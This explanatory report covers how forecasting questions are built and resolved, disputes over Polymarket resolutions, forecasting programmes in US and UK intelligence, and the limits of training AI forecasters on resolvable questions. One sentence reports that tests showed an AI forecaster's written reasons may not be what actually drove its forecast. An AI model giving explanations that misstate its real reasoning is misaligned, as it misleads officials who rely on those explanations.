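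The ratio somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because most of the interview questions in the comparison had already been filtered for informativeness, whereas the popular ones had only attracted many users. An answer to one of the interview questions due by 2030 would resolve about 1.2% of the uncertainty on average, so it would change a forecaster's view only slightly. The ratings came from only seven or eight people, who were predicting how much they would change their own minds. Those predictions can first be checked when the 2030 questions resolve.

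How informative a question is also depends on whose beliefs it is meant to change. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% chance and the experts gave it 16.8%. Learning whether anyone had built a general AI that meets several tests of alignment by 2070 would resolve 14.7% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. A question writer who wants to help a minister would therefore have to interview her, or someone who knows what she is unsure about.

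The second question in the table also shows that precise wording can lose part of what an expert meant. An expert had suggested an event in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives, causes significant harm and meets an inadequate response. The final version drops the inadequate response and resolves "yes" if any one of five events occurs, such as AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's population from much of their money for a year. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over possible financial crime. If each account had a different owner, that is more than 1% of the population. Routine fraud checks run by AI could therefore produce a "yes" if the freezes lasted long enough, even though the expert had something else in mind.

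### When the resolution is disputed

Even careful rules leave cases that require judgment. Polymarket ran a question on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket proposed to resolve the question "No" because nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline (Frances, 2026, *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*). It relied on a note it had added to the question's page after the dispute began. Traders complained that most of the $80 million in trades took place before the note appeared.

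A forecaster who gave the sale a 90% chance would have been right about the company, but that resolution would give her a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01. A model trained on the resolution would learn how Polymarket interprets its rules and be misled about what companies do.

Political forecasting questions can be hard to resolve because they depend on terms that diplomats also dispute. When Israel reached a truce with the Lebanese government, traders disagreed about whether it counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

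Polymarket leaves such disputes to holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they own. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, carried by Mint, found that in nearly one in five disputes over a year, at least one voter had money at stake. In most disputes, the ten largest holders cast more than half of the votes. UMA also fines those who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct answer. But this rule rewards voters for guessing how others will vote, and reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

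The overall damage to training is probably small. A Polymarket spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote, and at that rate AlphaBet's 1,028 training events would include about two. But the share is likely higher for truces and peace deals, which are hard to define. A foreign ministry would especially want a model to learn from those events.

### What governments did with forecasts

US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, trading in points instead of money. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside the agency's research mission, and the funding expired in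 2020.

The Good Judgment Project's polls were more accurate than the market, but none of the 25 national security professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use those forecasts in a finished report.

It is less certain that the market was more accurate than the reports by analysts who ignored it. The comparison relied on five other analysts to infer probabilities from those reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, argues that this evidence doesn't settle the matter. If he is right, the analysts who ignored the market may have lost less accuracy by doing so than its supporters think.

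When asked how such programmes could last, 15 of the 25 interviewees raised bureaucratic obstacles. No office was responsible for using the forecasts, and some analysts may have feared a permanent record of their errors. Fourteen interviewees said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 12 said too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned distrust of the method. The differences among the top three reasons are too small to rank them. Most interviewees knew the programmes through earlier involvement, so their views may differ from those of analysts who never looked at them.

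One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This can be true even when the better forecast earns a much better score. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $2 million and staying costs $20 million if the city falls. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fall is above 10%, so forecasts of 20% and 40% lead to the same decision.

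| Old forecast | Better forecast, which is correct | Gain in expected Brier score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.04 | Evacuate either way |
| 12% | 8% | 0.0016 | Changes from evacuating to staying |

The first correction improves the score 25 times as much as the second but does not help the ambassador. The Brier score in effect averages over decisions with every possible threshold, whereas her decision has only one. To be useful, a programme would have to find out its readers' thresholds. Another interviewee thought that the forecasting tools had been designed to make intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful".

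Citations can show whether analysts used the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts changed any decisions. A direct test would give forecasts to a random half of a group of officials facing similar choices, then compare the two halves' decisions. Samotin and colleagues cite research that comes closer to this test, in which telling homeowners their flood risk had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance. This shows that people can ignore a relevant number they are given, though the finding may not apply to ministers, who have staff to interpret probabilities for them.

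Britain started its own tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In about a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and other bodies made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. One question was whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. The American programme that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative announced in INFER (2023) that it would compare its forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar's on identical questions about science and technology. By then the British tournament had about 2,000 forecasters. There have also been tournaments for the Dutch government, according to *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. But participation is poor evidence of influence, since analysts hardly cited the American market even though it attracted more than twice as many forecasters as Cosmic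 Bazaar.

### What cheap AI forecasts would change

AI companies now offer forecasts to some of the same customers. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), an investor on Mantic's board says that companies and government agencies around the world are interested in its system and that some already use it. Mantic declined to name its customers. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reports the company's claim that its forecasts would transform decisions in business and policy. These accounts come mainly from people who sell or finance the product, and none identifies a decision that a forecast changed.

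Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers of forecasts, according to both Mantic's investor and a founder of Preseen. That makes sense, because a fund can compare every forecast with the market price and buy the asset if the forecast is far enough above it, while a ministry seldom has such a rule for acting on forecasts.

AI can remove some of the labor. A conditional tree took more than 20 interviews to produce, and combining four of its questions required forecasts for 16 sets of answers. McCaslin and colleagues found this so laborious that they asked only the superforecasters to do it. A language model could make these forecasts overnight, and they suggest using such models to help write and filter questions. More importantly, an official could ask her own question on the day she needs the answer, instead of hoping that a tournament had included it, which would address part of the complaint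 about relevance.

But few of the officials complained about cost or delay, and the American market's forecasts were already available on the classified network. One interviewee said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. Others said forecasts were interesting but didn't help with the choices they faced every day. An AI forecaster can write out its reasons, which a market price doesn't include, but the tests on EF-8B showed that these may not be the reasons that drove the forecast. An AI forecaster can also compare several policies if someone specifies them, but the comparison is only as good as its estimates of each policy's effects.

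Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a report on how to explain intelligence produced with AI to senior decision-makers.

Cheaper forecasts do little to change analysts' incentives. An analyst who feared a record of her errors has as much reason to fear AI forecasts, and perhaps more if AI might replace her. Many of the interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought a programme needed a powerful supporter, such as an undersecretary who demands to see the forecasts. Fifteen of the 25 favoured requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, while others expected that to become a box-ticking exercise. AI makes either approach cheaper to try, but it doesn't provide a programme with a powerful supporter.

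The interviews date from 2022 or earlier, before officials could question an AI forecaster at length. An official who found a bare 30% useless might react differently if she could ask what would raise it to 60%. That is a reason to test AI forecasts on real decisions, but support for the claim that they will succeed where the market failed still comes mostly from vendors.

### What training on resolvable questions neglects

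Training a model on the five alliance questions would reward it for forecasting troop numbers, exercises, budgets, votes and polls. Good advisers also do things this training would not reward, such as proposing that the minister offer the ally a new base, pointing out that she may be better off with a looser alliance, or telling her that she has asked the wrong question.

The model wouldn't necessarily lose these abilities, since it learned much of what it knows before this training. It is more likely to answer a different question from the one asked. If the minister asks whether the alliance is weakening, the model might give a precise forecast of troop numbers, because it was trained to make forecasts like that. The tests of whether OpenForecaster's training carried over to other tasks couldn't have detected this problem, because they used factual and academic questions rather than requests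 for advice.

The filters that remove ambiguous training questions add to the problem. Such a filter would remove a question about whether a government negotiated in good faith but keep one about whether it attended the talks. A model trained on thousands of filtered questions may therefore learn much more about predicting events like attendance than about judging good faith.

A trainer can correct part of this by giving more weight to questions that matter. Honest reporting remains the best strategy if each question's Brier score is multiplied by a weight fixed in advance, because the weight doesn't depend on the forecast. The weights could come from a conditional tree built with the officials who will use the model. Someone still has to choose the main event at the end of the tree, though, and no outcome can show that the choice was right.

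Weighting also makes the feedback noisier. If 100 of 1,000 independent, equally noisy questions each get ten times the weight of any other question, the set carries about as much information as 330 equally weighted questions.
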